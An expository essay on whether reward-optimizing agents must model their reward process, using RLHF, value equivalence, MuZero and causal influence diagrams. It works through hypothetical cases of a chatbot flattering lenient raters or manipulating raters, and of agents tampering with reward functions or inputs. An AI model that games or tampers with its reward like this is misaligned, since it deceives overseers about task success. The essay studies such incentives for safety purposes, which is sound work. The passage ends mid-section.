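# Must reward-optimizing agents model their own reward process?

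## Reward processes, sufficient models and three senses of modelling

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called an agent, on a numerical score, called its reward. The agent acts and receives a reward, and a learning algorithm changes the agent so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more common. The reward might come from code that reads the points in a video game, a sensor on a robot, or a person filling in a rating form. Researchers disagree about whether a competent agent has to represent the source of its reward, or whether it can act as well as possible without any information about that source. The question is partly practical, because an agent with a model of the source could use it to get a high score without doing the task. Developers would like to know whether every competent agent must have such a model.

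For example, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic recipe for training chatbots. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions, show people pairs of responses and ask which is better. They use those comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to predict what people prefer. The chatbot then writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

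The chatbot may be able to do well here without knowing anything about the raters. If they like a direct answer followed by an example, training can make such answers more likely, even in a network with no concept of a rater. But raters also get tired, disagree with each other and overlook errors in long proofs, and a system that kept track of such facts might sometimes find a higher-scoring answer than one that did not. This depends on what the system can observe and influence, and stating that dependence precisely requires some formalism.

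### The decision problem

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a transition rule $p(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, $r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$, and the value $v_\pi(s)$ is the average return from following $\pi$ starting in state $s$. Regret is how much less an agent gets than the best possible agent would. If the best response to a prompt scores 0.9 on average and the chatbot's responses score 0.7, its regret on that prompt is 0.2.

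The chatbot makes a very small MDP. In Lambert's account the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action, and there are no state transitions to speak of, because the next prompt comes out of a dataset whatever the chatbot wrote. Each episode is one response and one score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the resulting objective as

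$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big],$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the distribution $\rho$, $y$ is the response that the policy produces, and $r(x,y)$ is the score. No symbol in it stands for a rater. Everything about the people who made the comparisons has disappeared into $r$.

In practice, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, so a finished chatbot does not maximize the expression above even in principle. Developers can also treat a conversation of many turns as one episode, which brings state transitions back. Human preference is now only one of several sources of reward. Lambert describes how the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 ended its training by using reward models to score general prompts and automatic checks to score reasoning problems.

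### What produces the reward

The MDP frame treats $r$ as a given feature of the world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that although rewards come from the environment in the formalism, in practice something physical implements them, sometimes with a human in the loop. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) object more broadly in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational action cleanly separate the agent from the world it acts on. A real agent is part of that world, and so is the equipment that produces its reward.

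*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides the reward process into parts. The process typically contains an implemented reward function, which computes the reward, and a mechanism that collects the information the function uses. It may also contain a way for a user to update the function. In the chatbot's case, the implemented reward function is the reward model. Its information is the text of the prompt and the response, so if a response cites a court case, the reward model receives the citation but not the case itself. People can update the reward model by comparing more responses and retraining it on the results.

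Everitt and colleagues also distinguish the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind. The standard MDP has a single reward function, so it can't represent this distinction. When the two are separated, "maximizing reward" can mean maximizing either one, and an agent that gets a very high observed reward may do badly on the intended reward.

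Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next. The standard statistical model, due to Bradley, Terry and Luce, sets the probability that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ equal to $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $r$ is a response's score and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Because the formula uses only the difference between the scores, adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. No number of comparisons can therefore recover the absolute level of the scores, so some information about the raters is lost before the chatbot's own training begins.

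### Models that are good enough to act on

How much of all this does an agent need? The most useful formal answer comes from work on agents that plan with a learned model. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a model as a pair $\tilde m=(\tilde r,\tilde p)$, a guess at the reward function and a guess at the transition rule. Their test for a good guess uses the Bellman operator, the basic step by which planning algorithms improve an estimate of value:

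$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s)=\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s),\;S'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,A)}\big[\,r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\,\big].$$

Here $v$ is any function that attaches a number to each state, typically a rough estimate of value. The operator produces a new estimate for state $s$ by letting the policy choose an action $A$, collecting the reward $r(s,A)$, letting the world move to a next state $S'$, adding the discounted old estimate for that state, and averaging over the chance involved. Write $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ for the same operation with $\tilde r$ and $\tilde p$ in place of the true $r$ and $p$. The model is value equivalent to the world, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, when

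$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v=\mathcal{T}_\pi v\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and all }v\in\mathcal{V}.$$

A model can therefore be perfect for one use and poor for another. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) concludes that a model's fidelity is relative to a declared set of policies, value functions and outcomes.

To see what the definition demands about reward, let $\mathcal{V}$ include a constant function, one that assigns the same number $c$ to every state. It then makes no difference where the world goes next, and the Bellman update reduces to the policy's expected reward plus $\gamma c$. The term $\gamma c$ appears on both sides of the equation and cancels. What remains is the requirement that the model's expected reward match the true one in every state, for every policy in $\Pi$. If $\Pi$ contains, for each action, a policy that always takes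 it, the model must have the right expected reward for every action in every state. (Without a constant function in $\mathcal{V}$ the requirement loosens, since an error in $\tilde r$ can hide behind a compensating error in $\tilde p$.)

The definition places no condition on how the reward comes about. Suppose every rater in one office gives a certain response 0.7, while in another office seven raters in ten give it 1 and the rest give it 0. The expected reward is 0.7 in both offices, and a single model is value equivalent to both.

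This depends on what counts as the state. If the state records which rater is on duty, the expected reward in the second office differs from state to state, and the model has to get each one right. Grimm and colleagues prove that as $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$ grow, the class of value-equivalent models shrinks until only a perfect model is left. "Perfect" here means correct about every expected reward and every transition among the states in $\mathcal{S}$. A perfect model therefore includes how the raters' fatigue comes and goes if fatigue is one of the variables in $\mathcal{S}$, but not if the problem was defined with scores already averaged over fatigue.

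A follow-up paper relaxes the demand. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, require only that the model assign the correct value to each policy:

$$\mathcal{M}^\infty(\Pi)=\{\tilde m\in\mathcal{M}:\ \tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\ \text{for all }\pi\in\Pi\},$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the class of models under consideration and $\tilde v_\pi$ is the value of $\pi$ according to the model. They prove that if this holds for every deterministic policy, a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the world. Such a model is decision-sufficient: it keeps enough of the world to choose the best actions and may leave out the rest. The "rest" can be large. Suppose each state has two parts, $x$ and $y$, and the value of every policy depends on $x$ alone. Then the model can have $y$ behave in any way whatever and planning will not suffer. The colour of the rating form belongs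 in $y$. The raters' impatience with long answers belongs in $x$, at least if it varies from state to state.

Proper value equivalence guarantees correct long-run totals, but not correct predictions of the next reward. In the smallest case of a construction in the paper's appendix, the world alternates between two states, with a reward of 1 for leaving the first and 0 for leaving the second. With a discount factor of one half, the values of the states are 4/3 and 2/3. Now suppose a model in which the world never changes state, and each step gives a reward of 2/3 in the first state and 1/3 in the second. Every reward and transition in this model is wrong, yet the values are still 4/3 and 2/3.

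The chatbot does not have this latitude, because with one response per episode the value is the score. A model that is properly value equivalent for all policies must therefore have the right expected score for every response to every prompt. Acting well requires less, since a chatbot that always wrote the best response would have zero regret even if it contained no estimate of any score.

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, plans with a learned model that predicts reward. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three learned functions. The first turns past observations into a hidden state. The second, the dynamics function, takes a hidden state and a candidate action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and outputs a value and a suggested policy.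 MuZero searches ahead by applying the dynamics function repeatedly. The predicted reward is trained to match the reward received, which is points in the Atari games and $-1$, 0 or $+1$ at the end of the board games. The hidden state does not have to match the true state of the game. MuZero had no access to the rules, yet it matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which did, and it beat the best earlier system that learned without a model in 42 of 57 Atari games.

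If a person typed in the Atari scores instead of a program adding them up, and the numbers were the same, MuZero's training data and reward predictions would be identical. This is a very clear example of high competence that does not require a model of the mechanism producing the rewards. It is weaker evidence that MuZero has no such model, since its hidden state can encode whatever helps it predict.

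Three results count against calling MuZero's model value equivalent without qualification. Grimm and colleagues show that training a simplified MuZero reduces a measure of error in proper value equivalence, but only for its current policy. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 agents on each of two small control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and found that the learned model grew less accurate the further a policy departed from the one that had collected the data. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that training with MuZero-type losses can produce wrong models and wrong values when the learned model is stochastic, although the original MuZero's was deterministic. These results give no reason to think that good play needs a model of what produces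 the points. If anything, they suggest the opposite, since the agents played well with models that were unreliable even about value.

### Three senses of modelling

"The agent models its reward process" can mean at least three things, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

Reward prediction is knowing how much reward an action brings in a situation, without knowing why. MuZero's reward output is an example. Reward prediction can include learning a reward function that the agent does not know. Everitt and colleagues represent this case by giving the function a hidden parameter, which the agent can narrow down from past rewards without any theory of who set it or what could alter it.

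A reward-process model encodes the variables inside the process and how they change. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a process in which several labelers, each with their own reward function, may misreport their preferences to influence the final policy in their favor. A chatbot that encoded the average score of each response would have reward prediction. It would have a reward-process model if it encoded the separate labelers and the difference between what they like and what they report.

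Situational awareness is a system's knowledge that it is a trained or tested system and that the reward process applies to it.

As the two rating offices show, different mechanisms can produce the same expected rewards, so an agent can predict those rewards perfectly without knowing the mechanism. An argument that the agent must predict reward therefore does not establish that it must model the reward process. The argument must also show that the hidden variables affect what the agent should do, for instance because it can find out which rater it faces before it answers, or because its answer changes how raters score later answers. Neither is true in the one-response setup with anonymous raters.

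A system can also have a reward-process model without situational awareness. A language model may have absorbed enough about how annotators work to forecast how people paid by the item will grade an essay, as an economist studying the annotation industry might. It could do this without representing the fact that such raters are scoring its current response. Conversely, a system could have the information that it is in training but none about what its raters like. The three senses are therefore not successive levels, and evidence for one has to be checked separately before it counts as evidence for another.

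Arguments about incentives need similar care. Everitt and colleagues work out when influencing the reward process would benefit an agent, which is a fact about the agent's situation. They deliberately leave open what kind of agent could do so, and say that this might not require advanced causal reasoning.

### Four views

One view is that an agent needs to model a part of the reward process only if observing or influencing that part would change its best action. Researchers can often determine this from a causal influence diagram, a graph of what causes what and what the agent can observe. A second, more demanding view is that broad competence requires a model of the reward process. This view draws on theorems about world models. For example, *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) shows that value estimates for enough different goals determine how the world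 behaves, though it assumes the reward function is known. A third view, opposed to both, is that reward shapes behaviour without being represented, so training can leave a system with well-rewarded habits and no concept of reward. The fourth view is that varied training favours modelling the reward process without requiring it. A system may be able to use one model of the graders across many tasks instead of learning separate habits, but it could still manage with habits alone.

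## The view that it depends on the structure of the decision

Suppose a chatbot's answers go to a rater who is strict or lenient with equal probability. The chatbot can write a careful answer or a flattering one, with these average scores:

| | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Careful answer | 1 | 0.4 |
| Flattering answer | 0 | 0.9 |

Whether the chatbot has any use for information about raters depends on the table, on whether it observes any clue to the rater's type, and on whether its actions can change that type.

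*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides the definitions and theorems behind the view that what an agent has to model depends on the structure of the decision. The theorems establish what an agent benefits from observing, responding to or influencing.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes are variables, and its arrows never form a loop. The agent chooses the value of the decision node, $D$. An optimal agent maximizes the expected sum of the utility nodes, and the chatbot's only utility node is the score, $U$. All other nodes, such as the rater's type, $R$, are structure nodes. An arrow into a structure node or a utility node represents direct causal influence. An arrow into the decision node means the agent observes the variable the arrow comes from before it decides.

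Suppose the chatbot has no information about the rater's type and its answer does not change that type. The diagram is then $D\to U\leftarrow R$, where the answer $D$ and the rater's type $R$ both affect the score $U$. The first condition rules out an arrow from $R$ to $D$, and the second rules out one from $D$ to $R$.

The diagram contains no numbers. To get a full model, a researcher has to add a function for every node except the decision, plus a probability distribution over the random factors that the graph leaves out. The same diagram therefore fits the scores above and an office where both kinds of rater hate flattery. Everitt and colleagues say that a diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one model with that diagram has it. For each incentive, they give a graphical criterion and prove that if a diagram meets it, at least one model with that diagram has the incentive, and otherwise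 none does.

Several of the criteria use d-separation, a test for whether learning one variable can give information about another, given what one already knows. The test considers every path between the two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Any of the following blocks a path:

- a chain $X\to W\to Y$ whose middle variable $W$ one already knows;
- a fork $X\leftarrow W\to Y$ whose middle variable $W$ one already knows;
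- a collider $X\to W\leftarrow Y$, if one knows neither $W$ nor anything downstream of $W$.

Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, and d-connected otherwise. D-separated variables are independent, given what one knows, in every model with that diagram.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. It reads a step count, which depends on the person's physical activity, and an estimate of walking distance, which depends only on the step count. Once the program has the step count, the distance estimate adds no information about activity. Observing a collider, a variable with two causes, has the opposite effect, because it makes each cause informative about the other. The chatbot's answer and the rater's type are independent,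 but someone who learns that a careful answer scored 0.4 can conclude that the rater was lenient.

An observation is requisite if it could still carry information about the utility once the agent has fixed its decision and taken its other observations into account. In symbols, $X$ is requisite when

$$X\not\perp \mathbf{U}^D\ \big|\ (\mathbf{Pa}^D\cup\{D\})\setminus\{X\},$$

where $\mathbf{Pa}^D$ is the set of variables that the agent observes, $\mathbf{U}^D$ is the set of utility nodes that the decision can affect, and $\not\perp$ means "is d-connected to". Everitt and colleagues prove that every problem with a single decision has an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations. If the office prints its rating forms in random colours and the chatbot observes the colour, it can ignore the colour and lose nothing. This is the strongest formal support for the view, because it guarantees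 that an agent can do as well as possible without certain information.

### When nothing reveals the rater's type

If the chatbot has no clue to the rater's type, a careful answer averages $\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(0.4)=0.7$ and a flattering one averages $\tfrac12(0)+\tfrac12(0.9)=0.45$, so it should always be careful. It needs only these two averages to decide, and they contain no information about there being two kinds of rater. They also form a value-equivalent model of this problem, in the sense of the previous section.

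The rater's type nevertheless has value of information. A variable has value of information if the agent could earn more on average by observing it before deciding. The definition covers only variables that the decision cannot affect, since an agent can't observe the effects of a choice before making it. The value is the difference between the best achievable averages with and without an arrow from the variable to the decision. A chatbot that observed the type would be careful with strict raters and flatter lenient ones, for an average of $\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(0.9)=0.95$, so the type's value of information is 0.25. According to the graphical criterion, a diagram admits value of information for $X$ exactly when $X$ would be a requisite observation if the agent observed it. The type meets this criterion because it has an arrow directly to the score.

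But the chatbot has no way to gain the 0.25. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, raised this problem for the 2019 framework, which treated value of information as an incentive to observe. Under that framework, a pilot would have an incentive to observe the plane's altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair. Carey and colleagues therefore defined a response incentive. A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, setting that variable by hand to some value would change the decision in some circumstances. The diagram $D\to U\leftarrow R$ has no directed path from $R$ to $D$, so no policy can respond to the rater's type, and the type has no response incentive.

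Value of information is still a useful warning about what might happen if the diagram is wrong. *Understanding Agent Incentives* gives the example of a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards. Similarly, the chatbot's developers might believe that raters are anonymous when in fact strict raters tend to write longer prompts. The developers' diagram would then omit a route from the rater's type to the chatbot's decision, which a well-trained chatbot could exploit.

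### When a cue reveals the type

Now suppose every prompt arrives with a stamp, the cue $C$, which is blue for strict raters and yellow for lenient ones. The diagram gains the chain $R\to C\to D$ and keeps the arrows from $R$ and $D$ to $U$. The cue is a requisite observation because the path $C\leftarrow R\to U$ is a fork whose middle variable the chatbot does not observe. The best policy is to be careful when the stamp is blue and flatter when it is yellow, which averages 0.95. The best policy that treats all raters alike still averages 0.7, so ignoring the difference between raters now lowers the average by 0.25.

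A diagram admits a response incentive on a variable if a directed path (one that follows the arrows forwards) still leads from the variable to the decision after the arrows into the decision from non-requisite observations are deleted. Here the path $R\to C\to D$ remains, so the diagram admits a response incentive on the rater's type. The scores in the table do produce this incentive, because replacing a strict rater with a lenient one would change the stamp and, under the optimal policy, the answer.

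Meanwhile the type has lost its value of information in this model, because the stamp already reveals it. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which the diagram alone guarantees this combination. A university trains a program to predict applicants' grades. By assumption, race affects grades only through the high school an applicant attended, which the program observes. Race then has no value of information, because knowing it would not improve a prediction made from the high school. But the diagram admits a response incentive on race, because changing an applicant's race could change the high school and so the prediction. The program need not contain any information about race for this to happen, and could simply be a list of high schools with an average grade beside each.

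### When the chatbot can change the rater

Suppose the stamps are gone again, and the chatbot can give up 0.1 of its score to make the rater lenient, perhaps by opening with a joke that loses it some marks. The diagram now needs two nodes for the rater's type, $R_0$ for the original type and $R_1$ for the type at the time of grading. In their diagram of a program that recommends posts, Everitt and colleagues likewise separate a user's original opinions from the opinions that the posts have influenced. The chatbot's diagram has arrows from $R_0$ and $D$ to $R_1$, and from $R_1$ and $D$ to $U$.

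A decision now covers both whether to influence the rater and which answer to write:

| Decision | Average score |
|---|---|
| Careful answer, no influence | 0.7 |
| Flattering answer, no influence | 0.45 |
| Influence, then a careful answer | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Influence, then a flattering answer | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

The best choice is to influence the rater and then flatter.

An instrumental control incentive captures this kind of case. The definition asks whether the decision matters to the agent's utility by way of a particular variable $X$. Let $X_d$ be the value that $X$ would have had if the agent had chosen $d$, and let $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ be the total utility if $X$ took that value while the decision affected everything else as usual. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$, for an agent that has observed $\mathbf{pa}^D$, if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ has some alternative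 decision $d$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,\big]\neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal{U}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,\big].$$

Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the formula in *Incentives from a causal perspective* by imagining two copies of the decision. The first copy affects the world only through $X$, and the second affects it in all other ways. If changing the first copy changes the utility, the incentive is present.

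For the chatbot, the optimal decision earns 0.8. Suppose $R_1$ takes the value it would have under "no influence" while the decision's other effects stay the same. The rater keeps the original type, but the chatbot still writes a flattering answer and loses 0.1, so it averages $0.45-0.1=0.35$. Because this differs from 0.8, the chatbot has an instrumental control incentive on $R_1$. The graphical criterion for this incentive is a directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility node, here $D\to R_1\to U$. No arrow leads from $D$ to $R_0$, so the chatbot has no such incentive on the original type.

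The definition requires influence the agent actually has. If the chatbot could choose the rater's type without losing any reward, it would make every rater strict and earn 1 with careful answers. The type therefore has what Everitt and colleagues call value of control, even in the office where the chatbot can't affect raters.

A designer could also use the criterion to find a way to remove the incentive. In the example of recommended posts, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the program for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward, provided the predictions leave out the effect of earlier posts on those opinions. Carey and colleagues add that removing an incentive on one variable means little if another variable acts as its proxy, since an incentive on the proxy could lead to the same behaviour.

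Suppose the stamps come back and the joke is still available. After a blue stamp, a careful answer earns 1, while influencing the rater with the joke and then flattering earns 0.8. After a yellow stamp, plain flattery earns 0.9, while adding the joke earns 0.8, because the joke lowers the reward and the rater is already lenient. The best policy never influences anyone and averages 0.95, so in this case information about raters removes the reason to manipulate them.

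This result depends on the stamps being reliable. If they were right only 80% of the time, a careful answer would still be best after a blue stamp, with an average reward of 0.88. After a yellow stamp, flattery without the joke would average 0.72, and the chatbot would do better to tell the joke, which lowers its reward by 0.1 but guarantees a lenient rater. The joke stops being worthwhile only when the stamps are right more than eight times in nine.

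Even with perfect stamps, the formal incentive on $R_1$ remains. After a blue stamp, the optimal decision is a careful answer with no joke, which scores 1. If the copy of the decision that works through $R_1$ switched to "influence", the rater would become lenient and the careful answer would score 0.4. The two sides of the formula differ, so there is an instrumental control incentive, even though the agent does best by leaving the strict rater alone. The definition covers any effect on utility through the variable, including harm that the agent avoids. A developer who finds such an incentive therefore still has to work out whether manipulation would raise the agent's score.

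### What a diagram can establish

When a criterion fails, the incentive is absent whatever the numbers are, so a developer who knows the layout of a training setup can rule it out without knowing the tastes of its raters. When the criterion holds, whether the incentive is present depends on the numbers. Suppose the stamps are right with probability $q$. After a yellow stamp, the rater is lenient with probability $q$, so flattery averages $0.9q$ and care averages $0.4q+(1-q)=1-0.6q$. Flattery is better only if $q$ is above two thirds. If the stamps are right 60% of the time, they carry information about the rater, but following them averages 0.65 and ignoring them averages 0.7. The diagram is the same as with perfect stamps, but there is neither value of information nor a response incentive.

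In *Understanding Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that diagrams can overestimate incentives. They cite Christopher Meek's theorem that d-connected variables are dependent under almost all probability distributions, and they think the result could probably be adapted to incentives. The stamps are a counterexample to such an adaptation for value of information. At any accuracy between a half and two thirds, the stamp and the score are dependent, but the stamp does not change the best answer. This would still be true if the scores were slightly different, so such cases are not rare coincidences.

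The absence of an incentive to model something also doesn't mean that an agent won't model it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that recommends comedy, drama or something addictive to a user whose preference it can infer. The user watches anything that matches their preference and anything addictive. Matching the preference therefore always succeeds, but so does always recommending addictive content. Because one optimal policy ignores the preference, there is no response incentive on it, but training could still produce the policy that uses it. Similarly, a chatbot could have a detailed model of its raters in a setting where it gains nothing from having one.

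All of this assumes that the diagram is right and that the agent is optimal, and *Understanding Agent Incentives* calls perfect rationality an almost always unrealistic assumption. It also assumes that nothing else adapts. *Incentives from a causal perspective* gives the example of actor-critic learning, in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them. In the diagram, the actor's utility is the critic's score. The action affects the state of the world and the reward, but neither affects the critic's score for that action, so the actor has no instrumental control incentive on the state. Yet it behaves as if it had one, because training adjusts the critic to predict the reward. A similar problem could arise if developers keep retraining a chatbot's reward model. Within one round, there may be no path from answer to score through the raters, but over several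 rounds the chatbot's answers could change the raters' judgements and so the reward model.

Raters also make decisions of their own. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that causal influence diagrams describe a single agent in an otherwise random environment, whereas real systems interact with people and other artificial agents. A lenient rater who learns that the chatbot can read the stamps might mark flattery down, and the 0.9 in the table would fall. Everitt and colleagues accept that more information can lower an agent's expected utility when others react to the agent having it. Researchers have extended some of the criteria to several decisions and several agents, but the results in *Agent Incentives* cover one agent with one decision. An entire policy can count as that one decision, but the analysis then no longer shows which step an incentive belongs to.

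### From an incentive to a representation

The chatbot that influences its rater has an incentive to control part of its own reward process. It doesn't need a model of the rater to do this, because the four averages 0.7, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.8 are enough to find the best decision. An agent that tried each option many times and recorded its average scores would settle on opening with a joke and then flattering, without any information about why this works. It would have reward prediction but no reward-process model, and it would still manipulate people. Adding stamps doesn't change this much, since the chatbot then needs one average for each combination of stamp and decision.

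The diagrams therefore support one half of the view. If a part of the reward process has no response incentive and no instrumental control incentive, some optimal policy ignores it and gains nothing by influencing it. But an incentive to respond to or influence the rater does not imply that the agent must model the rater, because a short table can be enough to solve such a problem perfectly. Carey and colleagues say that their analysis is independent of the agent's architecture. It therefore applies to many kinds of agent but cannot show what is inside any particular one.

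An incentive can shape the behaviour of a system that does not represent it if the process that produced the system responds to the incentive. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent roughly as a system that would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects. A thermostat would not change its behaviour if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. By this definition, the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning similarly, since the training process adapts to changed consequences but the finished policy generally does not.

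Suppose the office swaps the colours of its stamps once training is over. A policy that had learned only to give careful answers when the stamp is blue and flattering ones when it is yellow would flatter strict raters and give careful answers to lenient ones. Its average would fall from 0.95 to 0.2, and retraining would bring it back to 0.95. The incentive to respond to the rater's type acted on the policy through training, but the policy itself may contain only the two rules about colours. If a chatbot read a notice about the swap and changed its behaviour at once, that would be some evidence that it connected the colours with the raters.

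Ward and colleagues point out that a causal influence diagram can be read as describing either the world or the agent's beliefs about it. This matters most for intention. They retell a case from the philosophical literature in which Louis, on the way to kill his uncle, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian who happens to be the uncle. Louis does not intend this death, because he believes the pedestrian is someone else. By their definition, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome.

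This definition separates two chatbots that behave identically. Both influence the rater and then flatter. One has a model that includes the rater, and it counts as intending to make strict raters lenient because, if they were going to be lenient anyway, flattery without the joke would earn 0.9, at least as good as 0.8. The other has only the table of four averages, so its own diagram is $D\to U$ and it can have no intentions about raters. Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive, but the incentives one finds depend on whose diagram one uses. They also define intention purely in terms of behaviour, and show that the two definitions agree if the agent adapts optimally to changes in its environment, which is a much stronger condition than doing well in one office.

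Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, apply similar reasoning to evaluators who make mistakes. In one example, a system learns to label code as correct or incorrect, with a human engineer as the evaluator. If the engineer cannot directly observe whether the code is correct, they can do no better than reward labels that match their own best guess. The paper calls a system that always gives the evaluator's best guess an evaluation simulator, and it calls a system robustly capable if its policy is optimal under every shift in the environment. It proves that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favor any robustly capable system over another may produce either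 an evaluation simulator or an honest system.

This fits the view well, since whether the best system must follow the evaluator's errors depends on whether those errors affect the reward. The word "simulator" can mislead, however, because the definition concerns the system's answers, not how it produces them. If the engineer always overlooks one kind of bug, a system could learn to label code with that bug "correct" without representing an engineer. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system's model of the world contains the same variables as the real environment, including the evaluator, so they don't consider systems that divide the world up differently.

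Sometimes even a policy for a single office needs something that tracks the rater. Suppose that instead of a stamp, each conversation contains three signs of the rater's type, each right 70% of the time and independent of the others once the type is fixed. The best policy flatters if at least two of the signs point to a lenient rater, and it averages about 0.79. If the signs arrive one at a time, the chatbot has to keep a count. A researcher who examined its internal state would find a variable that rises with the probability that the rater is lenient.

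That variable plays the same role in choosing an answer as a representation of the rater would, but nothing identifies it as representing a rater. It could equally represent "conversations in which compliments are well received". One could call it a model of the reward process in the minimal sense that it encodes a variable inside that process. However, it does not show that the chatbot represents anyone as scoring its answers, and it gives no sign of situational awareness. There would be more reason to say that the chatbot represents a rater if it also used the variable to predict other things about the same person, such as whether they check citations or how they would react to an answer unlike any it had tried.

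## What an agent must model when its reward function can be changed

The chatbot in the previous section could change its rater but not the scores each type of rater gave. An agent in the real world might be able to change the scoring rule too, since the rule is often a program on a nearby computer. Everitt and colleagues examine this possibility in a 2019 paper on reward tampering, and they published a revised version in the journal *Synthese* in 2021. They compare several agent designs that need different amounts of information about the reward process.

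An agent tampers, in the paper's sense, when it changes the process that determines its reward instead of doing the intended task. Exploiting a badly written reward function without altering it doesn't count. An agent can tamper by changing the implemented reward function. In one hypothetical example, a program that maintains computer systems notices that a variable in memory is almost perfectly correlated with its reward, and it overwrites the variable. An agent can also tamper with the function's inputs. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and then stop driving. Here the reward function works as designed but receives false information.

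The maintenance program doesn't need to know that the variable belongs to a reward function, because the correlation is enough. Everitt and colleagues make the related point that nobody can tell from a standard MDP whether an agent has tampered. Suppose that pulling a lever doubles the reward for every coin the agent collects afterwards. The lever could be a bonus the designers put into the game or a fault in the scoring program, and the MDP would be the same in both cases. To express the difference, a researcher has to label part of the state as the reward function. An agent that only maximizes reward can do without this label, though it matters to the designers.

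### Rocks and diamonds

In the formal model, the full state has two parts, an ordinary state $S_t$ and a reward parameter $\Theta_t$. The reward is $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, where $R$ is a fixed formula, and the agent's actions can affect both parts. The paper's main example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step the reward is

$$R_t=\Theta_t^{\text{diamond}}\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal area})+\Theta_t^{\text{rock}}\cdot(\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

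In the 2019 version, each parameter is either 1 or −1, and the agent can flip it by walking onto a particular tile. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the parameters start at 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

Suppose the agent can get one diamond and two rocks into the goal area. With the original parameters, the diamond alone gives a reward of 1 per step, and all three objects give 1 − 2 = −1. If the agent first flips the rock parameter, all three objects give 3. A standard agent therefore sets both parameters to 1 and collects everything.

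To do this, the agent only has to predict reward. It must track whether it has flipped the rock parameter, because a rock is worth −1 before the flip and 1 afterwards, but it can treat the tile as one more feature of the game.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues trace one remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code. The agent predicts what will happen under each policy and evaluates the result with the reward function it has now. At time $t$, a standard agent maximizes the expected value of the first sum below, and an agent with the remedy, which the paper calls a current-reward-function agent, maximizes that of the second:

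$$\sum_{k=t+1}^{m}R(S_k;\Theta_k)\qquad\qquad\sum_{k=t+1}^{m}R(S_k;\Theta_t)$$

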